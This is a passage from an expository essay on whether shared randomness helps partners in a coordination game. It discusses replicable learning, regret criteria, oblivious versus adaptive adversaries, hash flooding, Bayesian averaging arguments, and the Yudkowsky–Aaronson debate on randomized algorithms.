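*The Role of Randomness in Stability* (Hopkins and Moran, 2025) uses a definition of replicability that Russell Impagliazzo and colleagues introduced in 2022. An algorithm is ρ-replicable if, for every distribution the data could come from, two runs on independent samples with the same random string return exactly the same answer with probability at least 1 − ρ. The two runs correspond to the two partners, the unknown distribution to u, the samples to the partners' observations, and the random string to R. The answers also have to be accurate, so the algorithm cannot return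 the same answer every time.

In *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning* (2023), Dixon, Pavan and colleagues use a row of coins to explain why the runs need to share something. The task is to estimate a coin's chance of heads from n tosses. The chance of heads rises by at most 1/(10n) from one coin to the next, but the first and last coins are so different that no single estimate is accurate for both. Neighbouring coins are so similar that the algorithm's probability of returning any particular estimate differs by at most 0.1 between them.

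Now suppose that, for each coin, the algorithm has a usual estimate that it returns at least 2/3 of the time without a shared string. It must then return the first coin's usual estimate for the second coin at least 56% of the time. Any other estimate can appear at most 44% of the time, which is less than 2/3, so the second coin must have the same usual estimate as the first. The same reasoning applies to each coin in turn, so the first and last coins share a usual estimate, which is wrong for at least one of them.

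A task's global stability is the highest probability of agreement between two runs that an algorithm can guarantee without shared random bits. Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff proved in 2023, according to Hopkins and Moran, that it cannot exceed 1/2 for any non-trivial task. For a single coin, an algorithm can get arbitrarily close to 1/2 by estimating the coin's bias accurately and rounding the estimate to a multiple of a fixed number. Even if the true value lies near a rounding boundary, almost all runs return one of two answers. If these have probabilities p and 1 − p, two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 1/2. With their fixed threshold, the partners also match half the time at worst.

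### The number of shared bits

Two runs often need only a few shared random bits to agree much more than half the time. Hopkins and Moran prove that if a task's global stability is η, the smallest number of bits that brings agreement above 1/2 is between log₂(1/η) and log₂(1/η) + 1. Agreement with probability 1 − ρ takes at most log₂(1/η) + log₂(1/ρ) bits, rounded up. If η is 1/2, eight bits are enough for 99% agreement.

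A task with more parts needs more bits, but the number grows slowly. Dixon and colleagues consider estimating the chance of heads for d coins at once. They show that log₂(d/δ) bits, rounded up, are enough for a success probability of 1 − δ, and that the number of bits must grow at least in proportion to log d. For 1,000 coins and a 1% chance of failure, 17 bits are enough.

Hopkins and Moran's method also uses a random threshold. Each run applies an algorithm without shared randomness to many samples and records how often each answer appears. The runs use shared random bits to pick one of several thresholds. Each run then goes through the answers in an agreed order and returns the first whose frequency is above the threshold. With enough samples, two runs are likely to disagree only if the threshold is very close to some answer's true frequency. At most 1/η − 1 of the thresholds are that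 close. If η is 1/2 and there are eight thresholds, at most one is that close, so the runs disagree at most about 1/8 of the time.

The partners in the coordination game can do the same with three shared bits, which select one of eight thresholds with equal probability. With ε = 0.01, their observations lie in a window 0.02 wide. Spacing the thresholds 0.021 apart, from 0.9265 to 1.0735, ensures that the window contains at most one of them. The partners always match if the bits select a threshold outside the window. Even if u is exactly at the selected threshold, they match half the time, so their chance of a mismatch is at most 1/16.

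Their regret is largest near u = 1.0525, the second-highest threshold. If the bits select that threshold, the partners' expected utility is 0.25 + 0.25 × 1.0525, or about 0.513. If the bits select the highest threshold, both choose X and get 1. With any of the other six, both choose Y and get 1.0525. The average is (0.513 + 1 + 6 × 1.0525)/8, or about 0.979, so the regret is about 0.074.

The table shows the largest regret for different numbers of shared bits, with ε = 0.01 and thresholds 0.021 apart. The last row is for the continuous R described earlier.

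| Shared bits | Possible thresholds | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.074 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.053 |
| Unlimited | Any number from 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.047 |

The first two bits each cut the regret by about half. Later bits help less, because the outer thresholds are further from 1 and lead the partners to agree on the worse option more often.

### Tasks that need less than exact agreement

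For some learning tasks, no number of shared bits is enough. One example is learning a cutoff on a line, where points below an unknown number have one label and points above it have another. Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye (2026), in *Approximate Replicability in Learning*, therefore study three weaker requirements:

- The two runs only have to give the same label to any one given input, with high probability.
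- They have to give the same labels to most inputs.
- They have to return identical rules, but they may also share some unlabelled data.

Cutoffs become learnable under all three requirements, but meeting any of them still takes at least one shared random bit, even if the two runs only have to agree on half of the inputs. Hopkins and colleagues prove this with two inputs whose labels depend on two coins of unknown bias. The algorithm has to say which label is more common for each input, so there are four possible answers. Two runs must give the same label to at least one of the inputs more than 99% of the time.

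Without shared bits, the probability of each answer changes continuously with the coins' biases. If a coin always lands on the same side, an accurate algorithm almost always gives the corresponding label. A continuous function cannot get from below 1/2 to above it without passing through 1/2, and the Poincaré–Miranda theorem extends this fact to several dimensions. Hopkins and colleagues use the theorem to show that, for some pair of biases, two answers that differ on both inputs each have a probability of at least 0.1. Two runs then disagree on both inputs at least 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2% of the time, which breaks the requirement.

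Estimating an average is easier if the two runs only have to return similar numbers. Two estimates within α of the true average are within 2α of each other, so the runs don't need any shared bits. The coordination game is harder because the partners have to choose between X and Y, with no options in between. It would be just as easy if each partner instead named a number close to u and they lost utility in proportion to the gap between their numbers. Each could then name their own observation, and the two numbers would never be more than 2ε apart.

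## What is left of the guarantee if the random draw is also assumed to be bad?

Taylor's guarantee for partners who share R is that, at every value of u, their regret averaged over R is at most 2√ε + ε. On some draws their regret is much higher. Partners who distrust the draw as well as the utility function will therefore judge the shared threshold differently.

### Five ways to score a policy

Let r(u, R) be the partners' regret when the true value is u and the draw is R, averaged over the noise in their observations. For a given policy, these regrets form a grid with a column for each u and a row for each R. Each criterion turns the grid into a single score, where lower is better. E_u and E_R denote averages over u and R, and max_u and max_R denote the corresponding maximums.

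| Criterion | Score |
|---|---|
| Expected value | E_u E_R r(u, R) |
| Worst utility, average draw | max_u E_R r(u, R) |
| Worst utility for each draw | E_R max_u r(u, R) |
| Worst utility, worst draw | max_u max_R r(u, R) |
| Average utility, worst draw | max_R E_u r(u, R) |

Taking the worst utility for each draw models an adversary who sees the random draw R before choosing the utility function u. Averaging over utilities and then taking the worst draw would suit someone who has a prior over u but suspects the draw is rigged.

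For any policy, the first four scores never decrease from one row to the next. Expected value cannot exceed "worst utility, average draw", because an average over u is never larger than the largest value. Similarly, "worst utility for each draw" cannot exceed "worst utility, worst draw", because it is an average over R.

The remaining step compares max_u E_R r(u, R) with E_R max_u r(u, R). For any fixed u*, r(u*, R) is at most max_u r(u, R) on every draw, because the maximum is taken over all u, including u*. Averaging over R gives E_R r(u*, R) ≤ E_R max_u r(u, R). This holds for every u*, including the one with the largest average regret, so "worst utility, average draw" cannot exceed "worst utility for each draw".

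"Average utility, worst draw" also lies between expected value and "worst utility, worst draw", but it can be above or below the other two. Two made-up policies show this, given two equally likely values of u and two equally likely draws. The first policy has a regret of 1 on one draw and 0 on the other, whatever u is. The second has a regret of 1 at one value of u and 0 at the other, whatever the draw.

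| Criterion | Regret depends only on the draw | Regret depends only on u |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Worst utility, average draw | 1/2 | 1 |
| Worst utility for each draw | 1/2 | 1 |
| Worst utility, worst draw | 1 | 1 |
| Average utility, worst draw | 1 | 1/2 |

### Fixing the draw

Suppose the partners have agreed on policies that use R, and R turns out to be 0.3. Each partner then has a rule that depends only on their own observation and perhaps some private coin flips. They are therefore playing the game without shared randomness, where their regret is at least 1/2 for some value of u.

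The same is true of every other draw, although the bad value of u may differ. So max_u r(u, R) is at least 1/2 for every R, and both its average and its maximum over R are at least 1/2. However a policy uses R, it scores at least 1/2 under both "worst utility for each draw" and "worst utility, worst draw".

With ε = 0.01, a fixed threshold at 1, which ignores R, scores about 0.50003 under both criteria, so R could improve on it by at most 0.00003. This confirms gjm's remark that R doesn't help people who also fear the worst draw. It also shows that R doesn't help people who trust the lottery completely but face an adversary who sees the result.

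### The scores for ε = 0.01

The next table compares the fixed threshold at 1 with the shared random threshold T, which is uniform between 0.9 and 1.1. Where a criterion averages over u, u is uniform between 0 and 2. The figures come from applying the five formulas to Taylor's game and don't appear in her post.

| Criterion | Fixed threshold at 1 | Shared random threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.0033 | 0.0042 |
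| Worst utility, average draw | 0.50 | 0.047 |
| Worst utility for each draw | 0.50 | 0.525 |
| Worst utility, worst draw | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Average utility, worst draw | 0.0033 | 0.0060 |

The random threshold wins only under "worst utility, average draw", where its regret is less than a tenth as large.

Under expected value, partners with the fixed threshold lose utility only when u is within 0.01 of 1, which happens 1% of the time. Within that band they mismatch a third of the time on average and lose about 1 with each mismatch, so their expected regret is about 0.0033. A random threshold moves the band without narrowing it, so mismatches still add about 0.0034 to expected regret. Another 0.0008 comes from draws where u falls between 1 and T, because the partners then tend to agree on the worse option.

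An adversary who sees T can set u equal to it. If T is 1.1, the partners then mismatch half the time and get 0.25 + 0.25 × 1.1 = 0.525 instead of 1.1. Their regret is 0.575, and a slightly different u raises it to 0.576. If T is 0.9, the same calculation gives a regret of about 0.526. The average regret over all thresholds is 0.525, which is worse than the 0.50 for a threshold fixed at 1. Moving the threshold away from 1 only helps this adversary, because the partners then agree on the worse option a quarter of the time. If T is above 1, each mismatch also loses them more, since they could have had more than 1.

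The worst draw, R = 1, sets T to 1.1. This accounts for the 0.58 in the table and for the 0.0060, since with that threshold the partners usually choose X when u is between 1 and 1.1. The 0.0060 is calculated using the same bad draw for every u. Using the worst draw for each u separately and then averaging raises the score to about 0.056, because for every u between 0.89 and 1.11 some draw puts the threshold at or near u.

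### Planning for a fairly bad draw

Pessimism about the draw can also be partial. For each u, the partners could average their regret over only the worst tenth of draws. Regret is never negative, so this average is at most ten times the average over all draws. Averaging over only the worst fraction q of draws multiplies the largest average regret by at most 1/q.

| Draws considered at each u | Largest regret with the random threshold, ε = 0.01 |
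|---|---|
| All | 0.047 |
| Worst half | 0.093 |
| Worst tenth | 0.39 |
| Single worst | 0.58 |

For any fixed q, the regret still approaches 0 as the noise shrinks. With ε = 0.0001, the largest average regret over all draws is about 0.0046, so the average over the worst tenth of draws is at most about 0.046. Only partners who plan for the single worst draw gain nothing from R, whatever the noise level.

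### Why not agree on R = 0.5?

In a comment on jessicata's post, Dagon proposes agreeing on R = 0.5 in advance. That makes T exactly 1, so the proposal is the same as the fixed threshold in the table of scores.

In any single game, the partners would have done just as well by agreeing on the number the draw produced. To see why this doesn't settle the question, suppose R has only five equally likely values. The table shows the partners' regret for each draw at five values of u, again with ε = 0.01.

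| Draw | T | u = 0.92 | u = 0.96 | u = 1.00 | u = 1.04 | u = 1.08 | Worst of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 |
| R = 0.3 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| R = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| R = 0.7 | 1.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| R = 0.9 | 1.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Average | | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.52 |

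Dagon claims that every row, which fixes R, contains a value of u at which the partners do badly, while Taylor claims that the partners do well on average over R in every column, which fixes u. If the partners agree on R = 0.5, they play the middle row every time, and their regret at u = 1 is 0.50 instead of 0.10.

Another commenter, Laszlo_Treszkai, wrote that the partners will fail for some values of the random draw R, but that those values have a low probability.

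Dagon expected that the partners could get Taylor's second result by agreeing on a value of R in advance. Her first theorem rules that out, because partners with an agreed R are choosing independently. But Dagon was right about the case in which u comes from a known distribution, where some agreed value always does at least as well on average as a random one. In the table of scores, R = 0.5 has the lower regret under expected value.

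### What "R comes after u" means

Taylor told Dagon that the guarantee assumes R is chosen after u. Dagon asked how the order could matter when R is independent of u.

The order matters because the proof fixes u first and then relies on T being uniform whatever u is. If an adversary sets u equal to T, anyone who knows u also knows T, and the partners mismatch half the time. One way to exclude this is to assume that R comes after u.

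The guarantee depends on what the adversary knows about R when choosing u, not on when the partners draw R. Suppose the partners draw R on Monday and put it in a sealed envelope. If the adversary chooses u on Tuesday without opening the envelope, the guarantee holds. Now suppose the partners plan to take R from a computer's random number generator on Wednesday, and the adversary knows the generator's seed. The adversary can work out R on Tuesday and choose u to match, so the guarantee fails even though the partners draw R last.

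Dagon reached the same view in the discussion, writing that "sequence doesn't matter, but knowledge does". Knowledge of R is usually what makes u depend on it, but the guarantee can also fail without an adversary. For example, if the partners took R from the last digits of a share price and u depended on the same digits, the two could match by accident.

*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this point and compares two short programs. The first tosses a fair coin and then lets an adversary name heads or tails. In the second, the adversary names a side before the toss. An adversary who sees the coin can match it every time in the first program but only half the time in the second. An adversary who must fix every choice in advance matches it half the time in both, so the two programs are equivalent for that adversary.

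Secrecy alone isn't quite enough, however. In another of their examples, the program tosses a coin, and if it lands tails, the adversary has to make an extra choice before the one that counts. The adversary has written down its choices in advance, in the order "heads, tails". If the coin lands heads, the choice that counts is the first on the list, heads. If it lands tails, the extra choice uses up "heads" and the choice that counts is tails. The choice that counts therefore always matches the coin, even though the adversary never sees the toss.

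The partners could make the same mistake. Suppose a shared coin sets their threshold to 1.1 on heads and 0.9 on tails, and they play a practice round first only if it lands tails. If an adversary has set u to 1.1 in the first round and 0.9 in the second, u will equal the threshold in the round that counts, whichever way the coin lands. The draw must therefore not affect which value of u the partners face.

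### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

Computer scientists have studied these adversaries in work on online algorithms, which have to respond to each request before they receive the next. In paging, a standard example, a computer has room for k pages of data in its fast memory. Whenever a program needs a page that isn't there, the computer has to fetch it and remove another, without knowing which pages the program will need later.

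An algorithm is c-competitive if, for every sequence of requests, it makes at most c times as many fetches as someone who knew the whole sequence in advance, plus a constant. This is similar to measuring regret as a ratio. The sequence corresponds to u, and the algorithm's random choices to R.

A randomised algorithm's ratio depends on what the adversary who chooses the requests can see. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, distinguish three cases:

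- An **oblivious** adversary knows the algorithm but writes down all the requests before it makes any random choices.
- An **adaptive offline** adversary sees each response before making the next request. The algorithm's cost is compared with the lowest cost possible for the finished sequence.
- An **adaptive online** adversary also sees each response, but has to serve the same requests one at a time. The algorithm's cost is compared with what the adversary spends.

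Randomising helps greatly against an oblivious adversary. According to *Online algorithms* (Albers, 2003), no deterministic paging algorithm has a ratio below k, the number of pages that fit in fast memory, but a randomised one achieves 2(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k). For k = 100, the ratio falls from 100 to about 10.4. The randomised algorithm marks each page when a program requests it, and when it has to remove a page, it picks an unmarked one at random. If every page in fast memory is marked when it needs to fetch another, it first erases all the marks.

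Randomising doesn't help against an adaptive offline adversary. Ben-David and colleagues prove that if a randomised algorithm guarantees some ratio against this adversary, a deterministic algorithm guarantees it too. Their proof resembles the argument about fixing R. If no deterministic algorithm could guarantee the ratio, the adversary would have one strategy that beats all of them. Each outcome of the coin tosses turns the randomised algorithm into a deterministic one, so the same strategy would beat it on every outcome and therefore on average.

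The adaptive online adversary is less powerful. If a randomised algorithm has ratio c against this adversary, some deterministic algorithm has a ratio of at most c². Randomising can therefore lower the ratio, but not below the square root of the best deterministic ratio.

*Separations between Oblivious and Adaptive Adversaries for Natural Dynamic Graph Problems* (Bernstein, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple task that shows how large the gap can be. An algorithm must keep pointing to an item on a list while an adversary deletes the items one by one. An adversary who sees where the algorithm points can delete that item every time, so a list of 1,000 items forces 1,000 changes. If the adversary instead fixes the order of deletion in advance, and the algorithm picks each item at random from those remaining, it has to change only about 7.5 times on average. Bernstein and colleagues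 call this task artificial. Their own contribution is to show, under widely used assumptions about how hard certain computations are, that similar gaps exist for two standard problems on changing networks.

An oblivious adversary corresponds to "worst utility, average draw". In a single round of the coordination game, an adaptive adversary is no stronger, because it picks u before the partners choose and so has no choices to observe. It is stronger if the partners play many rounds with the same R.

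With ε = 0.01, the adversary at first knows only that T is between 0.9 and 1.1, and sets u to 1. If both partners choose X, T must be above 0.99, and if both choose Y, it must be below 1.01. If their choices differ, T is between 0.99 and 1.01. The adversary then sets u to the middle of the remaining range and repeats this. After four rounds the range is at most about 0.03 wide. Later rounds narrow it further, because each partner chooses Y half the time when u equals T. The partners' regret per round then rises to 0.5 or more, but they can prevent this by drawing a new R for each round.

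Pokutta and Xu (2021) make the same distinction in *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited*. They call an adversary anticipatory if it can use the algorithm's random draw for the current round, and non-anticipatory if it can use only earlier draws. Drawing a new R in each round protects the partners against any non-anticipatory adversary, even one that has seen every previous draw.

Pokutta and Xu compare taking a weighted average of expert predictions with following one expert picked at random. Suppose one expert predicts 0 and the other predicts 1. Their average, 1/2, has an error of 1/2 whichever expert is right. Tossing a coin to choose an expert also gives an expected error of 1/2 if the adversary doesn't know the result of the toss, but an error of 1 if the adversary does. Averaging avoids this risk because it involves no random draw. The partners can't average, because there is no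 option halfway between X and Y.

Confusing the two kinds of adversary has led to mistakes in published work. Pokutta and Xu examine a method for finding a plan that does well whatever the data turn out to be. In each round, one algorithm randomly picks a possible data set, and another responds with the best plan for it. The method returns the average of these plans. According to a published theorem, if every plan scored at least 1 on its own data set, the average plan would score nearly 1 on all the data sets.

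In Pokutta and Xu's counterexample, every plan scores at least 1 in its round, but the average plan scores −0.2 or less on its worst data set. Another available plan scores 0 on every data set. The theorem relied on a guarantee for non-anticipatory adversaries, which choose without access to the current draw, but the algorithm choosing the plans had access to the data set that the other algorithm had just drawn.

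The same distinction affects how hard a problem is to compute. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Mastin, Jaillet and Chin, 2014) considers tasks such as finding the cheapest route through a network when the cost of each road is uncertain. If the planner must commit to one route, finding the route whose largest possible regret is smallest is NP-hard (no efficient method is known, and most experts doubt that one exists). If the planner can choose a route at random, and the adversary knows the probabilities but not the result, there is an efficient method whenever one exists for known costs. The planner's largest expected regret is also never higher than with the best single route. A planner who assumes the worst draw loses both advantages.

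Mastin and colleagues call the adversary in their randomised problem "adaptive online" and use "oblivious" only for one who sets the costs first and lets the planner see them. By Ben-David and colleagues' definition, an adversary who knows the probabilities but not the result of the draw is oblivious.

### Hash flooding

Attackers have exploited predictable choices in real software. Many programs store data in a hash table, a set of numbered buckets. A formula called a hash function turns each item, such as a name, into a bucket number. To add an item, the program usually checks it against everything already in its bucket. This is fast if the items are spread evenly, but if they all land in one bucket, the program has to compare each new item with all the earlier ones. Doubling the number of items then roughly quadruples the total work.

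Random items almost never all land in the same bucket. With n items and b buckets, the probability is (1/b)ⁿ⁻¹. Someone who averages over likely inputs therefore has no reason to worry about a fixed hash function, just as the fixed threshold in the coordination game does well on average over u.

Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, tested deliberately chosen inputs on two versions of the programming language Perl, whose hash functions were fixed and publicly known. In about an hour of computing, they found roughly 100,000 strings that one version would put in the same bucket. They then timed both versions storing about 90,000 such strings.

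| | Perl 5.6.1 | Perl 5.8.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Strings chosen to attack Perl 5.6.1 | 6,506 seconds | under 2 seconds |
| Strings chosen to attack Perl 5.8.0 | under 2 seconds | 6,838 seconds |

As in the table of the five draws, each hash function has a set of inputs that defeats it but is harmless to the other. Crosby and Wallach also attacked Bro, a program that monitors networks for intruders. They made it miss up to 71% of the traffic it was supposed to check by sending it carefully chosen data at less than the speed of a dial-up modem.

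Crosby and Wallach recommended universal hashing, in which the program picks its hash function at random from a large family. For any two different inputs, only a small proportion of the functions in the family put both in the same bucket. They assume that the attacker has read the program's source code and so knows the family, but not which function the program picked. The program picks the function when it starts, before the attacker has sent anything, and the protection works as long as the choice stays secret.

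Programs can still lose this protection by mistake. Node.js (2026), the project behind a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, describes the standard defence as mixing a random number into the hash function each time the program starts. In July 2025 the project fixed a version that lacked this step. Its JavaScript engine had switched to a new hash function, and a gap in the configuration left the function's constants written into the code.

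## Does someone with probabilities over utility functions need randomness?

A person who has a prior over the utility functions and maximises expected utility usually gains nothing from a random number. The value of a randomised policy is an average of the values of fixed policies, and at least one of those must be as good as the average. jessicata's post accepts this. Taylor writes there that two Bayesians with a prior over u have no need to randomise, either together or separately. (A Bayesian is someone who puts probabilities on whatever they are uncertain about.)

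### The averaging argument

Suppose a policy depends on a random draw R that is independent of the utility function. Let v(r) be the expected utility, under the prior, of what the policy does when R = r. The whole policy is then worth

V = E_R[v(R)].

The average of v(R) is V, so v(r*) is at least V for some draw r*. The decision-maker can skip the draw and act as if R had come out as r*.

For example, if a person assigns probability 0.7 to u_A and 0.3 to u_B, tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 0.5, while choosing A has an expected value of 0.7. The person should therefore choose A without tossing the coin.

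The same reasoning shows that tossing a coin does no harm only when it chooses between equally good options. If no fixed policy is worth more than V, practically every draw must be worth exactly V. Icard, in *Why Be Random?*, gives the example of a driver at a stop sign on an empty road who worries that a patrol officer may be watching. Suppose stopping lowers the driver's utility by 1 and a fine lowers it by 100. The driver should go through if the chance of an officer is below 1% and stop if it is above 1%. Tossing a coin is just as good only if the chance is exactly 1%.

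The argument makes two assumptions, either of which can be false. The first is that the prior over utility functions stays the same when the decision-maker swaps the randomised policy for a fixed one. The second is that fixing the draw leaves a policy the decision-maker can carry out.

### Private and shared randomness

The argument covers private coins because one can treat all of them as a single draw. Suppose the partners in the coordination game know that u is 1.3, and each tosses a coin to choose between X and Y. The four combinations are worth 1, 0, 0 and 1.3, which average 0.575. Fixing both coins at "Y" gives 1.3. In general, if the partners' private draws are R₁ and R₂, some pair of values (r₁, r₂) does at least as well as the average over all pairs, so before the game partner 1 can adopt r₁ and partner 2 can adopt r₂.

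Shared randomness is even simpler, since the partners only have to agree on one value of R, as Dagon proposed.

With ε = 0.01, Taylor's guarantee is that the shared random threshold has a regret of at most 0.047 at every u, so its expected regret is at most 0.047 under every prior. By the averaging argument, for any prior, some fixed threshold between 0.9 and 1.1 also has an expected regret of at most 0.047. This is the easy half of the minimax theorem. For example, partners who are certain that u is 1 should avoid a threshold of 1 but can safely use 0.95, because both will then choose Y. The right threshold depends on the prior, and no fixed threshold does well at every u.

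*Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (Meshram, 2021) states the result for teams of any size. Each member sees part of an unknown state, and the team wants to minimise its expected cost under a known distribution of states. A coordinator who only sends the members random signals, private or common, cannot lower that cost if the signals are independent of the state, but can if they depend on it. In the coordination game, a message telling both partners whether u is above 1 would remove all their regret, but only because it gives them information about u.

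### Two ways to sort a list

Taylor compares the choice between the shared random threshold and a Bayesian policy to a choice between two versions of Quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list. Quicksort picks one item, the pivot, compares every other item with it, and moves smaller items to its left and larger ones to its right. It then repeats this on each part until no part has more than one item.

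This is fast if the pivots split the list fairly evenly. If each pivot is the smallest item left, each round removes only one item, and a list of 1,000 takes 999 + 998 + … + 1 = 499,500 comparisons.

Randomised Quicksort picks each pivot at random. Taylor's "Bayesian" version picks pivots to suit the lists that its user expects. Someone who expects most lists to be already sorted might always pick the middle item, which splits a sorted list in half. The table shows the number of comparisons for 1,000 distinct items, assuming that partitioning keeps the items in each part in their original order.

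| Starting order | Pivot: first item | Pivot: middle item | Pivot: random item (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already sorted | 499,500 | about 8,000 | about 11,000 |
| Shuffled (average) | about 11,000 | about 11,000 | about 11,000 |
| Smallest in the middle, largest at the ends | about 250,000 | 499,500 | about 11,000 |

For example, the list 4, 2, 1, 3, 5 is in the last order. Its middle item is the smallest, and this remains true each time the middle item is removed (taking the left of the two middle items when the number of items is even).

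If 99% of lists are already sorted and the rest are shuffled, the middle pivot needs about 8,000 comparisons on average, fewer than the random pivot. If the unsorted lists instead have their smallest item in the middle, the random pivot is better once they make up more than about 0.6% of the total. Taylor concludes that the Bayesian version works better when the prior is accurate, while the randomised version is simpler, easier to prove things about, and reliable even against an adversary.

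### Priors that nobody can write down

Paul Christiano, commenting on Taylor's post, agreed that randomness is never useful for showing that an algorithm works well on average under the agents' own prior. But he objected that specifying the true prior is usually "hideously intractable". He suggested that a wiser Bayesian would want a policy that works well on average under the real prior, even though nobody can write that prior down, and would again need randomness to prove that a policy does this.

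A guarantee that holds under every prior is equivalent to a worst-case guarantee over utility functions. If a policy is worth at least v under every utility function, it is worth at least v on average under any prior. The converse holds because a prior can put all its weight on a single utility function.

In the two-option example, let π be the probability of u_A. Option A is worth π and option B is worth 1 − π, so at least one of them is always worth 1/2 or more, as the averaging argument implies. But someone who doesn't know π can't tell which one, and only the coin is worth 1/2 whatever π is. Christiano's claim is thus compatible with the averaging argument, because some fixed draw does at least as well as the coin for each prior, but no single fixed draw does so for all priors.

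A strict Bayesian can resist Christiano's conclusion by putting probabilities on the candidate priors. If they give a 60% chance to π being 0.9 and a 40% chance to its being 0.2, the overall probability of u_A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and they should take A. Christiano's argument therefore applies only to people who cannot work out such probabilities or don't trust them. It is hard to believe anyone would have this problem with two utility functions, where a single number is enough, but much easier to believe for a list of 1,000 items, where a prior would have to cover every possible order and the number of orders has 2,568 digits.

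### Yudkowsky and Aaronson

A similar debate took place on the same forum's predecessor. In *Worse Than Random*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued that randomness can improve an algorithm only if some step of it does worse than random, and that anyone who knows which step that is should be able to design an even better algorithm without randomness.

His example is a lock with 160,000 combinations. Someone who enters 0-0-0-0 over and over will probably never open it, so entering random combinations is an improvement. But random guesses can repeat, so they take 160,000 tries on average, and there is a 37% chance the lock is still closed after that many. Going through the combinations in order takes about 80,000 tries on average and never more than 160,000.

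Yudkowsky allowed exceptions for adversaries and for cases where using all one's knowledge would take more computing than it saves. A commenter called GreedyAlgorithm applied this to Quicksort. Sorted lists are much more common in practice than they would be by chance, so a simple rule such as using the first item as the pivot runs into its worst case too often. Choosing the pivot at random avoids this with little extra computing. But if nobody is choosing lists to make the sort slow, one can test several fixed rules on a large sample of real lists and keep the best.

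The next day, Yudkowsky's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008) took up a case where randomness seems to bring a provable gain. An algorithm has to answer a series of yes-or-no questions with advice from n experts. Each expert starts with a weight of 1, and the algorithm halves an expert's weight after each mistake. If it always gives the answer with more weight behind it, and the best expert makes m mistakes, the algorithm makes at most

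2.41(m + log₂ n)

mistakes. If it instead gives each answer with a probability proportional to the weight behind it, its expected number of mistakes is at most

1.39m + 2 ln n.

The difference comes from questions where slightly more than half the weight is on the wrong answer. The first version always gets these wrong, while the randomised version gets them wrong only about half the time.

Yudkowsky argued that the proof treats the environment as an opponent who can anticipate everything except the random numbers. If this opponent also knew the random numbers, the better bound would no longer hold. He predicted that the version without randomness would do better on real problems, where the environment is rarely so hostile. A commenter named Richard simulated experts whose errors were independent and found that the randomised version did worse on average.

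Yudkowsky also pointed out that a lower upper bound doesn't prove that an algorithm makes fewer mistakes. That is true in general, but here the randomised algorithm does have a better worst case. Suppose one expert always says yes and the other always says no. An opponent who can predict a deterministic algorithm can make it wrong on all 100 of 100 questions, while the better expert is wrong on at most 50. The expected number of mistakes for the randomised version is then at most about 71.

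The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson replied with a case where the gap is much wider. Suppose a string of 1,000 bits has exactly 250 ones, either all in the left half or all in the right half, and the task is to find out which. For any fixed order of checking the bits, some string requires 251 checks. A position picked at random has about a 25% chance of holding a one, so random checking takes about four checks on average.

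Commenters complained that Aaronson was comparing an average with a worst case. They said a fixed order would do just as well if the string itself were random, which is true of an order that alternates between the two halves. But Aaronson's average is over the algorithm's own draws, and it holds for every string. His standard corresponds to "worst utility, average draw", while his critics used expected value.

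The two men agreed on the mathematics. Aaronson wrote that randomness provably never helps if one fixes the probability distribution of the inputs, and he justified this with the averaging argument. Yudkowsky didn't dispute the bit-string example but wanted people to replace "in the worst case" with a fuller description of the assumed opponent.

They did disagree about what to do in practice. Yudkowsky thought that if you can't treat an environment as effectively random, it probably has enough structure to be worth exploiting. Aaronson answered that programmers usually have only a vague idea of their inputs and want their programs to work anyway. The averaging argument can't settle this, because it proves that a good fixed draw exists without showing how to find it. Computer scientists don't know whether randomness ever makes an otherwise infeasible computation feasible. Most experts expect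 it doesn't, at least in the standard sense of "feasible", which ignores slowdowns that a programmer might care about a great deal.

### A driver who forgets

Someone who knows every probability and utility can still do better by randomising. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described an example in 1997, the absent-minded driver. The driver's route has two exits that look the same, and on reaching one, the driver cannot remember whether they have already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

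A driver who doesn't randomise must do the same thing at both exits, since they can't tell them apart. They get 0 if they always leave and 1 if they always drive on. If they drive on with probability p at each exit, tossing afresh each time, their expected utility is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

The averaging argument fails because fixing the draws can leave a plan that the driver cannot follow. With p = 2/3, the tosses come out as "drive on, then leave" with probability 2/9, which is worth 4. To follow this plan, the driver would have to know which exit they were at. A single coin toss that settled what to do at both exits would not help either, because it would only choose between "always leave" and "always drive on".

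A commenter on *Worse Than Random* suggested that randomness can substitute for memory, and gave encryption as another example. Many encryption schemes need a new number for each message. A computer that remembers how many messages it has sent can use that count. One that may lose count can draw numbers at random, but they must be longer to make repeats unlikely. With 32-bit numbers, a counter doesn't repeat for over four billion messages, while random numbers will probably repeat within about 77,000.

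### Agents who must follow the same policy

Choosing at the two exits is like having two people choose when they must follow identical instructions. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes two self-driving taxis that choose between two groups of passengers, one going home and the other going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis choose different groups and 1 if they choose the same group.

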